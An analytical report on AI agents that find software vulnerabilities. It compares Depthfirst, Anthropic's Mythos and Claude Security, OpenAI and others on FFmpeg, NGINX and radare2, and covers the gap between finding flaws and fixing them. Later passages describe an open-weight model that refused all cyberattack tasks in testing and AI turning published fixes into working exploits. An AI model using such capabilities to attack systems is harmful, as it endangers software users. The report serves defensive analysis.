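In June the total rose to 21. The Next Web's *An AI agent found 21 zero-days in FFmpeg for $1,000* reported that one of them dated from 2003. (A zero-day is a flaw that the maintainers don't yet know about.) Nine had CVE numbers (CVE-2026-39210 to CVE-2026-39218), and the maintainers had fixed the others, which had no numbers. These fixes are good evidence that the flaws were real, since maintainers are unlikely to change their code in response to false reports.

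Depthfirst used an internal system on NGINX, but Depthfirst's *21 Zero-Days in FFmpeg* credits the company's "production" agent. If that means the agent customers use, the FFmpeg result is more relevant to a company deciding whether to buy the product.

### Was Depthfirst ten times cheaper than Mythos?

Depthfirst said its FFmpeg scan cost about $1,000 in computing. It compared this with the roughly $10,000 that Anthropic reportedly spent on several hundred Mythos scans of the same program. Depthfirst had no access to Mythos and used older models, so it presented the result as evidence that "the system around the model can matter as much as the model itself".

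Both costs may be accurate, but they aren't enough to determine which system is better value, because the budgets were different and the first flaws in a program are usually the cheapest to find. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and every $1,000 of scanning finds a fifth of those that remain. The table shows what the same scanner would achieve with different budgets.

| Budget | Flaws found | Average cost per flaw |
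|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 20 | $50 |
| $2,000 | 36 | about $56 |
| $5,000 | about 67 | about $74 |
| $10,000 | about 89 | about $112 |

The scanner's cost per flaw is more than twice as high with the largest budget, although the scanner is the same. Someone who ran it for only $1,000 could advertise a tenth of the cost without mentioning the 80 flaws it missed. Nobody has measured how many flaws Depthfirst's agent or Mythos missed in FFmpeg.

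The order of the scans matters too. If the maintainers had already fixed the flaws that Google and Anthropic reported, Depthfirst had a harder job, which makes its result more impressive. But different tools tend to find different flaws, so a new tool can do well on code that another has already searched. If Anthropic had gone second, it might have announced flaws that Depthfirst had missed.

Depthfirst advertised its 12 flaws as "overlooked by next generation AI models". It couldn't know this from Anthropic's public record, though it may be true of most of them. Anthropic (2026) has outside security firms check its findings before it reports them, and it publishes the details only after a waiting period, so Mythos may have found some of the same flaws without Anthropic having disclosed them yet. Anthropic's website now lists at least five FFmpeg flaws that Claude found, including the one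 described in *ANT-2026-4YJK1P9J · ffmpeg/ffmpeg*, which an outside firm confirmed and rated high severity.

It is also unclear how Depthfirst counts flaws. It gave the same cost of about $1,000 for 12 flaws in May and for 21 in June, or about $83 and $48 per flaw. Perhaps both announcements describe one scan, and Depthfirst was still waiting for some of the fixes in May. The $1,000 covers only computing, not the salaries of the people who built the harness. Those could easily be hundreds of times as much, though Depthfirst can spread them over many scans.

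A fairer test would run both systems on the same old version of FFmpeg with the same budget, then count the flaws found by both and by only one. Suppose the first system finds 20 flaws and the second finds 30, including ten that the first also found. The second system found half of the first one's flaws, so its recall may be about 50%, and the program may have about 60 flaws in total. That total would probably be too low, because both systems find the easy flaws and miss the hard ones, but it would still be far more useful than two separate lists. Depthfirst's announcement counts only new flaws, so nobody can make this estimate from it.

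Anthropic has published this more controlled kind of comparison, but only between its own models. It runs the models on about 1,000 open-source projects and grades the worst crash each model can cause. With one run at each of about 7,000 starting points, Mythos caused more than twice as many crashes in the two mildest grades as the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos also took full control of a program in ten cases, which Opus 4.6 never did. So a better model helps a great deal, at least in Anthropic's harness.

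Depthfirst's narrower claim still holds. Its agent found 21 real flaws in a program that two leading AI companies had just searched, using a small budget and models that anyone could pay to use.

### Linux, Chrome, OpenClaw and Apache

In its May announcement, Depthfirst also said it had found flaws in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system that most servers use), Google's Chrome browser, the AI assistant OpenClaw and the Apache web server. It gave no flaw counts, severity scores or CVE numbers for any of the four, explaining that maintainers were still reviewing some of the reports.

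Some of these flaws may well have public records that aren't in the announcement. The announcement alone doesn't show whether the Chrome flaw was dangerous or trivial. All four projects receive a great many reports, so their names alone are much weaker evidence than the NGINX and FFmpeg fixes.

The flaws that Depthfirst has described in NGINX and FFmpeg are all memory errors in C code. Missing checks like the clinic's matter more to most of its customers, but those that Depthfirst finds in customers' private code normally aren't made public. The public record is therefore good evidence that the company's agents can analyze low-level software, but weak evidence that they can find missing checks.

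### What did the April scan leave in NGINX?

Other researchers kept finding flaws in NGINX after Depthfirst's scan. The NGINX project has listed 23 more since the May fixes, and 21 of them affect version 1.30.0, the last release before those fixes. The project rates four of the 21 as "major", a higher rating than it gave any of the four flaws Depthfirst found.

One of those four, like NGINX Rift, scored 9.2. It had been in the code since 2011, and F5 fixed it on 15 July, as Private DevOps' *nginx Patches Three CVEs, One a 9.2 Critical Bug* reported.

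Another flaw with a score of 9.2 became public on 17 November. Otto (2026), in *It’s NGINX’s turn to cause vulnpocalypse headaches*, described five flaws that researchers disclosed that day, each with a working exploit. The worst, CVE-2026-123007, affects NGINX versions from 1.9.5, released in 2015, and lets an attacker run code on the server without logging in. The security company Xint found four of the five with an automated harness, which produced serious findings within 90 minutes after a researcher gave it about 50,000 lines of NGINX code.

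Xint combined the attack with a second flaw, in Linux, to take full control of the machine. But the attack that the security company Rapid7 demonstrated requires about 128 gigabytes of traffic and a fast connection, and it works only with certain processors. Xint found that 98.9% of the 11.94 million NGINX servers whose version it could identify were running an affected release, but it couldn't tell how many had the vulnerable feature turned on.

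F5 also credited Rapid7, Wiz and Ikotas Labs in its advisory. Wiz, working with several partners, had independently found two of the same flaws. Separate teams probably found the same old flaws at about the same time because they all had access to better AI models. Those models were not available to Depthfirst in April, so Xint's success may come partly from scanning seven months later.

Xint's chief executive, Brian Pak, told Otto that others had targeted NGINX with AI but that "none found this critical bug". He didn't name Depthfirst, though its scan was among the best known. His remark is a sales pitch much like Depthfirst's about Mythos, and both are weak because the company that scans last can point to any bugs the earlier ones missed.

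By a rough count based on NGINX's short descriptions, 16 of the 21 later flaws are memory flaws, the kind Depthfirst's system reported in April. Adding Depthfirst's four makes 20 known memory flaws in version 1.30.0. If the April scan covered the whole program, its recall for memory flaws was at most 20%, and lower if NGINX contains others that nobody has found yet. Fuzzers and human reviewers had missed all 20 for as long as the flaws had been in the code, so finding 20% in six hours would still be a good result.

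This calculation depends on the scope of the scan. Depthfirst wrote only that it had analyzed "the NGINX source code". It didn't list the files its agents examined, the features they turned on or the number of times they searched each part. The worst November flaw is in the code for HTTP/2, a newer way for browsers and servers to exchange data. The agents may have missed it because they never examined that code, or because they examined it and didn't recognize the flaw. A customer would be exposed either way, but the remedy would be a longer scan in the first case and a better agent in the second.

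Two of the later flaws are harder to excuse. One is in the same part of NGINX as NGINX Rift, and the other is in the part where Depthfirst found the two-byte error. Both were present in April, and the agents had clearly examined at least some of the code around them. NGINX doesn't name the finders in its list, so Depthfirst may have reported one or both after April. Depthfirst's publicity may also have led others to search the same code more closely.

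The agents may have identified some of the later flaws as possible bugs and then dismissed them. Depthfirst's platform is supposed to report only flaws that its agents can trigger, and an agent would have difficulty triggering one that requires 128 gigabytes of traffic. A list of the possible bugs the system dismissed in April, like the list Moveworks received during its trial, would show whether this happened.

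## Can a security startup compete with the large AI laboratories?

Anthropic and OpenAI, which make AI models that security startups build on, are among Depthfirst's strongest competitors. Both offer tools that search customers' code for flaws, and Anthropic also scans important open-source projects for free. Depthfirst argues that a security company can still win because a good model is only one part of a good product.

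### What the laboratories offer

Anthropic introduced Claude Code Security on 20 February 2026 as a limited preview for Enterprise and Team customers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cybersecurity stocks drop after Anthropic debuts Claude Code Security* (2026). In its announcement, *Claude Code Security*, Anthropic invited open-source maintainers to apply for free access.

Anthropic now calls the product Claude Security. A customer chooses a repository, and Claude searches it, rechecks each suspected flaw and writes a patch for a person to approve. In *Claude Security*, Anthropic advertises that the product catches access-control flaws that rule-based tools often miss. Depthfirst describes its own product in almost the same way. Enterprise customers got a public beta in the spring and could start scanning without building anything, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Rolls Out Claude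 Security for AI Vulnerability Scanning*.

Anthropic has been more careful with Mythos, its most capable series of models. In April it gave the first Mythos model to a small group of organizations that secure critical software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had similar models. On 21 August it began letting Enterprise customers use Mythos 5 for Claude Security scans at no charge beyond the normal token price (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). These customers see the findings but can't give the model other instructions.

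On 8 October, Anthropic announced OSS Scanner, a free service that periodically scans open-source projects, in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). It accepts established projects that matter to infrastructure and users' security, and nobody at Anthropic checks the reports before they go out. Penetration testers assessed 97 serious findings from an early version. Anthropic said 85 met its standard for disclosure, 11 were genuine but duplicates, and one was wrong, as Pogorelec reported in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026).

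OpenAI's equivalent is Codex Security. *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (Tal, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that running it with three GPT-5.6 models cost between $0.47 and $21.92 for each known flaw it located. The maintainer of radare2, a tool for taking programs apart, had early access to Daybreak, another OpenAI security offering, and fixed everything it found. Anthropic's scanner later sent the project 372 more reports, and the maintainer found no false positives among them, according to *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026). The scans were months apart, which biases the comparison in Anthropic's favor.

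Google's Big Sleep agent found 13 flaws in FFmpeg. It had earlier found a memory flaw in the SQLite database that extensive fuzzing had missed, according to Galea Curmi and Wilde's *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026). In October 2025, Google DeepMind announced a second agent, CodeMender, which writes fixes.

### Older vendors and other startups

Snyk, Checkmarx, Veracode and Black Duck have sold static analysis tools for years, and they have customers, sales staff and contracts that Depthfirst lacks. Snyk also lets coding agents call its analyzer, so a customer can use both.

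Xint, which found the serious NGINX flaws in November, and XBOW, whose agents attack running applications, are closer matches for Depthfirst. A company with capable engineers may not need either, because the software firm Vercel gives away DeepSec, an open-source harness that works with many models, so users pay only for the model.

Corma raised $60 million in a seed round led by Sequoia Capital (Forlini, *Corma raises $60M from Sequoia, Khosla Ventures*, 10 August 2026). That is $20 million more than Depthfirst's Series A. Corma also trains its own models, but they search logs and audit records for signs of an attack. Its chief executive, Alon Pluda, said most of this work has nothing to do with coding. Corma therefore competes with Depthfirst more for staff and security budgets than to do the same job.

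### Which event moved security companies' shares?

In the Series B announcement on 31 March, Mithani cited "recent public-market reactions" as a sign that AI would disrupt older security products. Depthfirst didn't name an event, but security shares had fallen sharply twice in the previous six weeks, both times after news about Anthropic.

The first fall in security companies' share prices followed the launch of Claude Code Security on Friday 20 February. JFrog, which stores and checks companies' finished software, lost nearly 25% that day. On Monday, CrowdStrike, Datadog and Zscaler fell by around 11%. CSIS, a Washington think tank, reports these figures in *AI-Driven Code Analysis* and concludes that investors overreacted. CrowdStrike mainly watches running computers for attacks, which Claude Code Security doesn't do. Share prices recovered somewhat in the following days. Forrester's *Claude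 Code Security Causes A SaaS-pocalypse In Cybersecurity* called the reaction both accurate and excessive, and JFrog's fall the clearest signal.

The second came on Friday 27 March, four days before Mithani's remark. Anthropic had left nearly 3,000 draft files publicly searchable, and Fortune reported that the files described a powerful new model, Mythos, according to Stocktwits' *CRWD, PANW, OKTA, ZS Stocks Tumble*. By mid-afternoon in London, CrowdStrike was down 5.4% and Tenable, which sells vulnerability scanners, was down 8.3%. The bank Berenberg pointed out that Claude could already do this kind of work in principle (ShareCompare, 2026). Analysts at another bank, Stephens, thought a model like Mythos might increase threats, so customers would still need just as much security.

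Mithani probably had both falls in mind. They show that investors feared for older security companies, but investors were reacting to an AI laboratory entering the market, which threatens Depthfirst at least as much. CSIS considered Snyk, Checkmarx, Veracode and Black Duck the most exposed. All four were privately held, so share prices couldn't reflect the damage to the companies most like Depthfirst.

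### Depthfirst's argument and the reply

Depthfirst thanked the laboratories for their models when it launched free credits for open-source projects in May, saying that "each advance gives defenders more capability to build on". If every security company can use the same models, a better model gives none of them an advantage over the others. They differ instead in their harnesses and their context about the customer's code, which determine whether engineers can trust and use the results. Depthfirst also says that a company can train a small model for one job and run it much more cheaply than a general-purpose model.

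A laboratory can counter each of these steps. It can use its best model in its own product before offering it to others, build a good harness, and ask customers for the same context. Its next cheap general-purpose model may also outperform the startup's specialized one within months.

### Does the harness matter more than the model?

Tal and colleagues tested nine combinations of tools and models on 20 open-source web applications with 108 known flaws. One combination used the security review command built into Claude Code, which is a separate product from Claude Security. With this command, the model is instructed to ignore one class of flaw and to report two others only when it is extremely confident. When the researchers replaced these instructions with their own general audit prompt on 19 of the applications, the same model, Claude Opus 5, found 93 of 105 flaws instead of 83 and cost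 37% less.

Anthropic's harness was therefore limiting its model's performance. A startup could compete by building a better one, but the improvement came from a different prompt, which a customer could also write.

Changing the model made a similar difference. With the original instructions, Opus 5 found 85 of the 108 flaws and the cheaper Sonnet 5 found 73. Each combination ran only once, so neither gap is precise.

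A harness can also make a correct finding less useful by reporting an imprecise location. Codex Security with GPT-5.6 Sol identified the right file for 80 flaws but came within two lines of the right places for only 34. It often reported the start of a function instead of the dangerous line below it. An engineer could probably find the flaw from there, but an agent writing an automatic fix might change the wrong line.

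In the same test, Snyk's static analysis tool found 89 of the 108 flaws, slightly more than Opus 5, and scanned all 20 applications in eight minutes. A product that found every flaw would find only 1.2 times as many as Snyk's tool, far short of the eight times Depthfirst claims. However, all the researchers work for Snyk, and they chose or planted the flaws themselves. The set also includes only three authorization flaws, the type found at the clinic. Snyk's tool found none of them, while Claude Code found two or three depending on its settings. Depthfirst's claim may hold for authorization flaws, but this test suggests it doesn't hold for web flaws in general.

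Galea Curmi and Wilde varied the harness more systematically. They used DeepSec on a real program whose flaws weren't public, so the models couldn't have memorized them. Four models searched it with a minimal prompt, then with a detailed one that listed types of flaws and common false alarms. In a third version, the researchers added a map showing how the program's functions connect and how attackers' input could reach them. The table shows the average number of confirmed flaws over two runs.

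| Model | Minimal prompt | Detailed prompt | Detailed prompt and map |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80 | 86.5 | 80 |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 | 91.5 | 87 |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 | 71.5 | 42 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13 | 21 | 25.5 |

The detailed prompt helped every model, and it more than doubled the result for GLM-5.1, a mid-range open-weight model. But GPT-5.5, the frontier model in this test, gained only 8%. If models keep improving, the advantage a startup gets from detailed prompts will probably shrink.

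The map is the part that most resembles Depthfirst's component graph. When added to the detailed prompt, it helped only the weakest model. GLM-5.1 found far fewer flaws with the map, though it may have stopped searching sooner, since those runs cost about a third as much. Two runs per version are too few for exact conclusions, but more context clearly doesn't always help, and Depthfirst would need to show that its own map helps.

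A more precise kind of context did much better in Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles*, published on 2 December 2026. A logic bug, like the one in the clinic's website, breaks a rule that the program should follow, often without causing a crash. The researchers took 21 old bugs from four open-source projects and gave Mythos 5 the code from before each fix. They tried each of four methods three times per bug.

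A more complicated harness evidently doesn't always find more bugs. An agent that reviewed the code found 11 of the bugs, and one that tried to prove informally that the code was correct found eight. Two methods that were more elaborate found none, as Pogorelec reported in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026). One combined the model with a fuzzer, and the other combined it with symbolic execution, which works through a program's possible paths mathematically.

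When the researchers then told the model which rule each program was supposed to follow, the code review found 20 of the 21 bugs and the informal proofs found all of them. This is the best outside evidence for Depthfirst's argument about context. For the clinic, the equivalent rule might be "Patients may see only their own results." But the researchers supplied the exact rule that the code broke, and a customer can't do that for a flaw nobody has found. A list of 200 rules, most of which the code obeys, would help less.

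Anthropic also ran the simple code review, without the rules, with different models. Sonnet 4.5 found one bug, Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found 15. The models may have memorized some of these bugs in training, since all 21 were public, but the researchers also found new ones in macOS and the Rust compiler.

Both sides have a point. Good instructions can make up for the weaknesses of a mediocre model, and precise context can nearly double a strong model's results, but the same method found three times as many bugs after about a year of progress in models. A startup also benefits from that progress, as long as it can use the new models.

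Harnesses may also become easier to copy. *MetaVul* (2026) describes an AI agent that repeatedly rewrites a harness, tests each version on known flaws and keeps the best. The paper then tests the finished harness on new examples, with both the original model and a different one. If this works well, a company could get a competent harness by paying for computing time instead of hiring a team like Depthfirst's.

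Context is harder to copy because it belongs to the customer. Depthfirst collects written rules and developers' feedback, and a customer would lose some of that by switching. But Anthropic can ask for this context too, and OSS Scanner already lets maintainers explain which inputs an attacker could control and how to rate severity.

### Does a small specialized model stay cheaper?

In March, Depthfirst claimed that dfs-mini1 cost a tenth to a thirtieth as much to run as frontier models. By the autumn, customers could make a similar saving with general-purpose models. In a larger part of Galea Curmi and Wilde's study, 24 combinations of models and tools searched the same program. The table shows the average number of confirmed flaws per run for four of them.

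| Model | Flaws found | Cost per flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.5 | $1.34 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.5 | $1.25 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 105.5 | $0.11 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 93.5 | $0.05 |

GPT-5.6 Luna found more flaws than Opus 5 at about a twelfth of the cost per flaw. GLM-5.3-Flash cost about a 27th as much, based on its list price. Neither is a specialized security model. In Codex Security, Luna found 11 more flaws than GPT-5.6 Sol for a 35th of the total cost.

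Neither study included a Depthfirst model, which might be even cheaper or better at smart contracts. But a customer would now compare dfs-mini1 or its successor with Luna, and the saving over Luna may be only a few cents per flaw, which would matter less than a small difference in false alarms.

Depthfirst can retrain as newer open-weight models appear, and it announced dfs-large1 less than five months after dfs-mini1. Most of the work in specialized training goes into collecting tasks and building a reliable grader, and a company can reuse both with a newer model. That makes them a better investment than any single model. Depthfirst still has to pay for each training run, and each new model has to beat general-purpose models that have improved in the meantime.

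### Depending on a competitor

The claim that everyone benefits from better models was only partly true in 2026. Depthfirst acknowledged in May that access to the most advanced capabilities was limited, though it expected this to change quickly. In August, Anthropic put its best model, Mythos 5, into Claude Security immediately, while its partners' competing security products did not yet have it. Anthropic cited safety, because people with direct access to a model can steer it toward attacks.

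Access to ordinary models can also be a problem. The database company Materialize found that both Anthropic and OpenAI had become more restrictive, and Anthropic's safeguards blocked some attempts to find bugs in Materialize's own software. Users can apply for an exemption, as the company explained in *Finding Bugs using LLMs*. A funded security company would probably get one, but the laboratory can change the terms and also sets the price its competitors pay for its models.

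A startup without the best model may be at less of a disadvantage than Anthropic's publicity implied. In *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models*, Vidoc Security reported finding some of the same flaws as Mythos with models that anyone could use. The security company AISLE reported similar results with cheaper models. But these flaws were already public, so the researchers knew which programs to search, which is much easier than finding an unknown flaw. Real-world results also vary. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, written by a former penetration tester, Mythos found only one minor flaw in the file-transfer program cURL, while Firefox and Palo Alto Networks had the opposite experience.

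Depthfirst could fall back on open-weight models, which no laboratory can withdraw once people have downloaded them. With the detailed prompt, GLM-5.1 found 83% as many flaws as GPT-5.5, but 28% of its reports were false or impossible to confirm, compared with 6.5% for GPT-5.5. A startup that relied on such a model would need better filtering, and its own harness and training could be most valuable there.

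### Where a startup may have an advantage

A startup can use models from several laboratories at once, whereas Anthropic has little reason to put OpenAI's models in Claude Security. That freedom could help a startup find more flaws. Galea Curmi and Wilde confirmed 265 flaws across the 24 combinations in their main test, but the best single combination found only 160 in two runs, and 38 flaws were each found by only one combination. A product that ran several cheap models and merged their reports could beat any one of them, provided it also removed the extra false alarms. Depthfirst already uses multiple language models, though it hasn't shown how much this adds.

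Depthfirst also tests running applications and blocks malicious packages. CSIS expects live testing to become more important as AI makes scanning code cheaper, because source code alone often can't show whether an attacker could exploit a flaw. Claude Security, as Anthropic describes it, mainly reads code and proposes patches. A laboratory could add live tests, but these require access to customers' systems and more work for each customer, which suits a specialist company better.

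Free scanning poses a limited threat to Depthfirst's sales because OSS Scanner covers only open-source projects, while Depthfirst's customers pay it mostly to check private code. But the free service makes it harder for Depthfirst to advertise by finding flaws in famous programs, since Anthropic may find them first. Depthfirst has committed up to $5 million in credits to open-source projects, and Anthropic has committed $35 million. Each company values its credits at its own prices, so the credits probably cost them much less to provide.

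Depthfirst faces harder competition for customers that already pay for Claude. They can turn on Claude Security in their existing account and pay only for what they use, while Depthfirst has to persuade them to sign a second contract and give another company access to their code. To do that, it needs to find serious flaws that Claude Security misses, or save engineers enough time to cover its price. Neither Depthfirst nor Anthropic has published a comparison of the two products on the same code.

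## Are flaws fixed as fast as AI finds them?

Depthfirst's agents found four real flaws in NGINX within six hours, and F5 released the fixes 22 days after hearing about the flaws. Once a flaw is reported, somebody has to write, review and release a fix, and the people who run the software have to install it before they are protected. AI has made finding flaws much faster, but most of the later work still happens at human speed.

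Anthropic's published counts show how large the gap has become. They cover the flaws its Claude models found in open-source software between November 2025 and 2 November 2026.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Flaws that Claude models suspected | 37,966 |
| Suspected flaws that outside security firms checked | 6,376 |
| Flaws that those firms confirmed | 6,009 |
| Flaws that maintainers heard about | 5,087 |
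| Flaws that maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Flaws that maintainers fixed | 629 |

Maintainers had fixed about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. That figure understates their speed, because many of the reports were probably only weeks old. Anthropic had launched its free scanning service less than a month earlier. It had also sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, so some may be wrong.

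VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a less flattering count. Between 8 September and 2 November, Anthropic's total of suspected flaws grew by 11,813, while the number marked as fixed in its public ledger rose from 202 to 217. It's unclear why the ledger shows far fewer fixes than Anthropic's headline figure of 629. On either count, Claude finds flaws far faster than people fix them.

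### Where a fix can stall

The first delay can come before a maintainer learns of a flaw. Anthropic says human review limits how many flaws it can report. The outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but only 1,862 had been reported to maintainers by that route. Some of the rest were duplicates, and others were waiting for someone with time to report them.

A maintainer then has to understand the flaw and either write a fix or test one that came with the report, because a careless fix can break the program for everyone who uses it. Many open-source maintainers do this in their spare time.

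Releasing the fix isn't always enough either, because companies that build open-source code into their products have to copy each fix across. In August 2018 the developers of lighttpd, a small web server, fixed a flaw without getting a CVE number for it. According to TechRadar's *BMC flaw left unchecked for 6 years hits Intel and Lenovo servers*, AMI used lighttpd in software for managing servers remotely and missed the update. Intel and Lenovo servers still had the flaw six years later. AMI would have had a better chance of noticing the fix if the flaw had been given a CVE number.

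Last, administrators have to install the update, which may mean restarting machines that a business depends on.

Most of Depthfirst's named customers can get fixes to users faster because they run their own websites. When a programmer merges a fix, the company can put it on its servers the same day, and users don't have to install anything. For these customers, the share of fixes that developers merge is a useful figure.

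### What an 80% merge rate leaves out

Depthfirst said in its March 2026 Series B announcement that developers accept and merge 80% of the fixes it recommends. If this is right, it is a good result, because developers have to maintain the code they merge and have little reason to accept a bad change to please a supplier.

Depthfirst didn't say how many fixes it had proposed, so its 80% merge rate could mean eight out of ten or 8,000 out of 10,000. The rate also leaves out flaws for which the platform proposed no fix. Suppose the platform reports 100 flaws and proposes fixes for the 40 easiest. If developers merge 32 of those, the merge rate is 80%, but 68 flaws remain.

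The severity of the flaws also matters. Updating a package is often a one-line change that a developer can approve in a minute, while changing who may read a patient's file takes much more thought. Suppose the platform proposes fixes for 90 minor flaws and 10 serious ones. If developers merged 79 of the minor fixes and one of the serious ones, Depthfirst could still advertise an 80% merge rate with nine serious flaws unfixed.

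Depthfirst also did not report whether the fixes worked and stayed in place. Its platform is supposed to repeat the original attack after each merge, so the company should know how often the attack still works. It could also count how many fixes developers rewrote before merging, and how many they later removed because the fix broke something else.

### How good are AI-written patches?

EVMbench and CyberGym-E2E give some idea of how often AI models can remove a flaw without breaking the program. The best models succeeded on 41.5% of EVMbench's patch tasks and 65.9% of CyberGym-E2E's tasks. An agent can fail a CyberGym-E2E task by not finding the flaw as well as by not fixing it. Newer models would probably do better on both.

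A patch can also pass automated tests even though a maintainer would reject it. Suppose a program reads a list from a file without checking the length stated there. Five functions use the list, and one of them crashes when the stated length is wrong. Adding a check to that function stops the crash and passes the test, but the other four functions still have the problem. A better patch would check the length once, when the program reads the file.

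pancake, the lead developer of radare2, saw this kind of mistake in patches that Anthropic's scanner supplied in the autumn of 2026. The flaws were real, but the patches often needed reworking. Some fixed the symptom and not the cause, some ignored design decisions that mattered to the fix, and some left similar bugs in nearby code. This is one developer's experience with one program, and pancake doesn't give a count. It still shows why Depthfirst's 80% would mean more if the company had separated fixes that developers merged unchanged from those they had to repair.

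Other AI-written patches have worked well. FFmpeg's maintainers applied Depthfirst's, as the company reported in May.

### 372 reports for one maintainer

radare2 has more than a million lines of code, and pancake maintains it mostly alone, as a hobby. In October, soon after Anthropic announced its free scanner, pancake applied for a scan. Two weeks later, at one in the morning, 372 reports arrived at once. Each explained a flaw and included a way to reproduce it.

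The project's rules call for fixing and publishing any known flaw within 24 hours, which was impossible here. NowSecure, the mobile security company that employs pancake, set aside a couple of weeks for the work. With help from several AI agents, pancake fixed about 200 of the flaws in four days. This suggests that AI can greatly speed up fixing when a capable developer has time to direct it, but most hobby projects don't have an employer willing to pay for that time.

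The agents also kept finding more flaws. Following up one of Anthropic's reports could uncover another four bugs, and the 372 reports grew into roughly 1,500 findings, including duplicates and problems that would need a broader redesign. Even so, pancake may have had a longer list after four days of fixing than at the start. Each flaw also needed an advisory, so pancake had to assess its harm and trace when it entered the code. Eventually pancake wrote a new program just to manage the advisories.

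Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had far more people for a similar job. According to pancake, it began its AI-assisted work in February 2026, and Firefox 150, released on 21 April, fixed 271 flaws found by Mythos. More than 100 developers took part over roughly two months. That is fewer than three fixes per developer, compared with 372 reports for one person at radare2.

pancake's daily rate was much higher than Mozilla's, but the comparison is unfair to Mozilla. A mistake in a Firefox update can break the browser for an enormous number of people, so each change needs more testing. Mozilla's developers presumably had other work too.

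Reports are also a burden when they don't lead to fixes. VulnCheck counted 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner about curl, a file-transfer program. The maintainers decided that 19 didn't describe vulnerabilities and six described minor ones, and they hadn't yet decided on the other nine. Some of the 19 may describe ordinary bugs worth fixing, but someone still had to read every report to find out.

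### Free scans for open-source projects

Depthfirst offers maintainers help through the Open Defense Initiative, which it launched on 12 May 2026 with up to $5 million in platform credits.

To qualify, a project must be important to a lot of other software or to critical infrastructure. Depthfirst's *Open Defense Initiative* describes checks meant to keep attackers from getting a free list of flaws in a popular program. Applicants must show a link to the project, such as an email address on its domain, and confirm the application publicly. They also need authority to merge changes, or permission from somebody who has it. Finally, Depthfirst asks a second maintainer to confirm that the application is legitimate. Projects that depend on one person, such as radare2, most need help but could have trouble with that last step.

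The Depthfirst launch announcement named FFmpeg, Envoy and Kata Containers as partners. Envoy routes traffic between the parts of large websites, and Kata Containers isolates programs that share a server. The announcement also listed 14 projects that Depthfirst was scanning on its own initiative, including Linux, OpenSSH and curl. Trustin Lee, who founded Netty and Armeria, two of the 14, praised the program in the announcement.

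FFmpeg has the clearest public results of the three partners, with 21 flaws found by June. But Depthfirst had already found at least 12 of them when it launched the program, so the total doesn't show what the credits achieved.

The credits pay for computing, but what maintainers mainly lack is time. Suppose a scan costs a project $10,000 in credits, ten times what Depthfirst says it spent on computing for FFmpeg. Then $5 million would buy 500 scans. If each found ten flaws, maintainers would receive 5,000 reports. Anthropic had sent about that many by November, and only about one in eight had led to a fix by then. The program will help most if Depthfirst's patches are good enough to merge with little work, or if the company sends reports no faster than maintainers can deal with them.

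### How soon will attackers have the same tools?

Depthfirst justified the program by arguing that defenders have "a narrow window" before freely downloadable models catch up with the best ones. Attackers could then search for flaws without an AI lab's safeguards limiting them.

*Open-weight models*, a collection of Epoch AI's research findings, estimated on 16 October 2026 that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity. The leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. In May, Epoch AI estimated a four-month gap in general ability, so open-weight models seem to lag further behind in security than in other areas.

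Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) got a similar result with slightly older models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

Counting back six or seven months from Epoch AI's estimate gives March or April, and Anthropic announced Mythos in April. So open-weight models may have come close to Mythos's level within about six months of Depthfirst's warning, but such estimates are too rough to show whether the models have reached it. A high test score also doesn't guarantee that a model is equally good at finding unknown flaws in real programs.

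The worry about safeguards is well founded too. GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model, refused none of the tasks involving cyberattacks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A company can't block the misuse of a model that people have already downloaded.

The best closed models keep improving, however, and each new one finds flaws that earlier models missed. If attackers continue to get similar models about six months later, defenders with access to the closed models have that long to fix the new flaws. Defenders can also use open-weight models, as pancake did with one from DeepSeek. Whether six months is enough depends on how long fixes take to reach users.

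Attackers don't seem to have used many of the flaws found by AI yet. VulnCheck tracked 442 CVE records for flaws that Anthropic found and knew of attacks on only two. It can't count attacks that nobody noticed, and some of the flaws had been public for only a short time. But the low number suggests that maintainers with a long list of flaws should worry most about the few that attackers will want to use.

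### The race after disclosure

Attackers don't need to find a flaw themselves once its details are public. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned in June about AI's effect on cyberattacks. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) raises the concern that AI leaves organizations less time between the discovery of a flaw and the first attacks.

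A fix can reveal the flaw, because anyone can compare the old code with the new. On 29 October, Epoch AI reported that, for six Firefox releases, GLM-5.3 had turned published fixes into working attacks before users received the update. Firefox normally updates itself, but the danger lasts longer for software that people have to update by hand.

One of the two flaws that VulnCheck knew attackers had used was in Rejetto HFS, a free program for sharing files from your own computer. The security company Horizon3.ai found the flaw with Mythos. 三村 (2026) reported in *Horizon3、Claude Mythosを使いRejetto HFSの重大な脆弱性 CVE-2026-61500を発見* that it could let a stranger take over the server and that VulnCheck saw attacks from 1 October. Attackers had moved similarly fast in May, when they tried to exploit NGINX Rift within three days.

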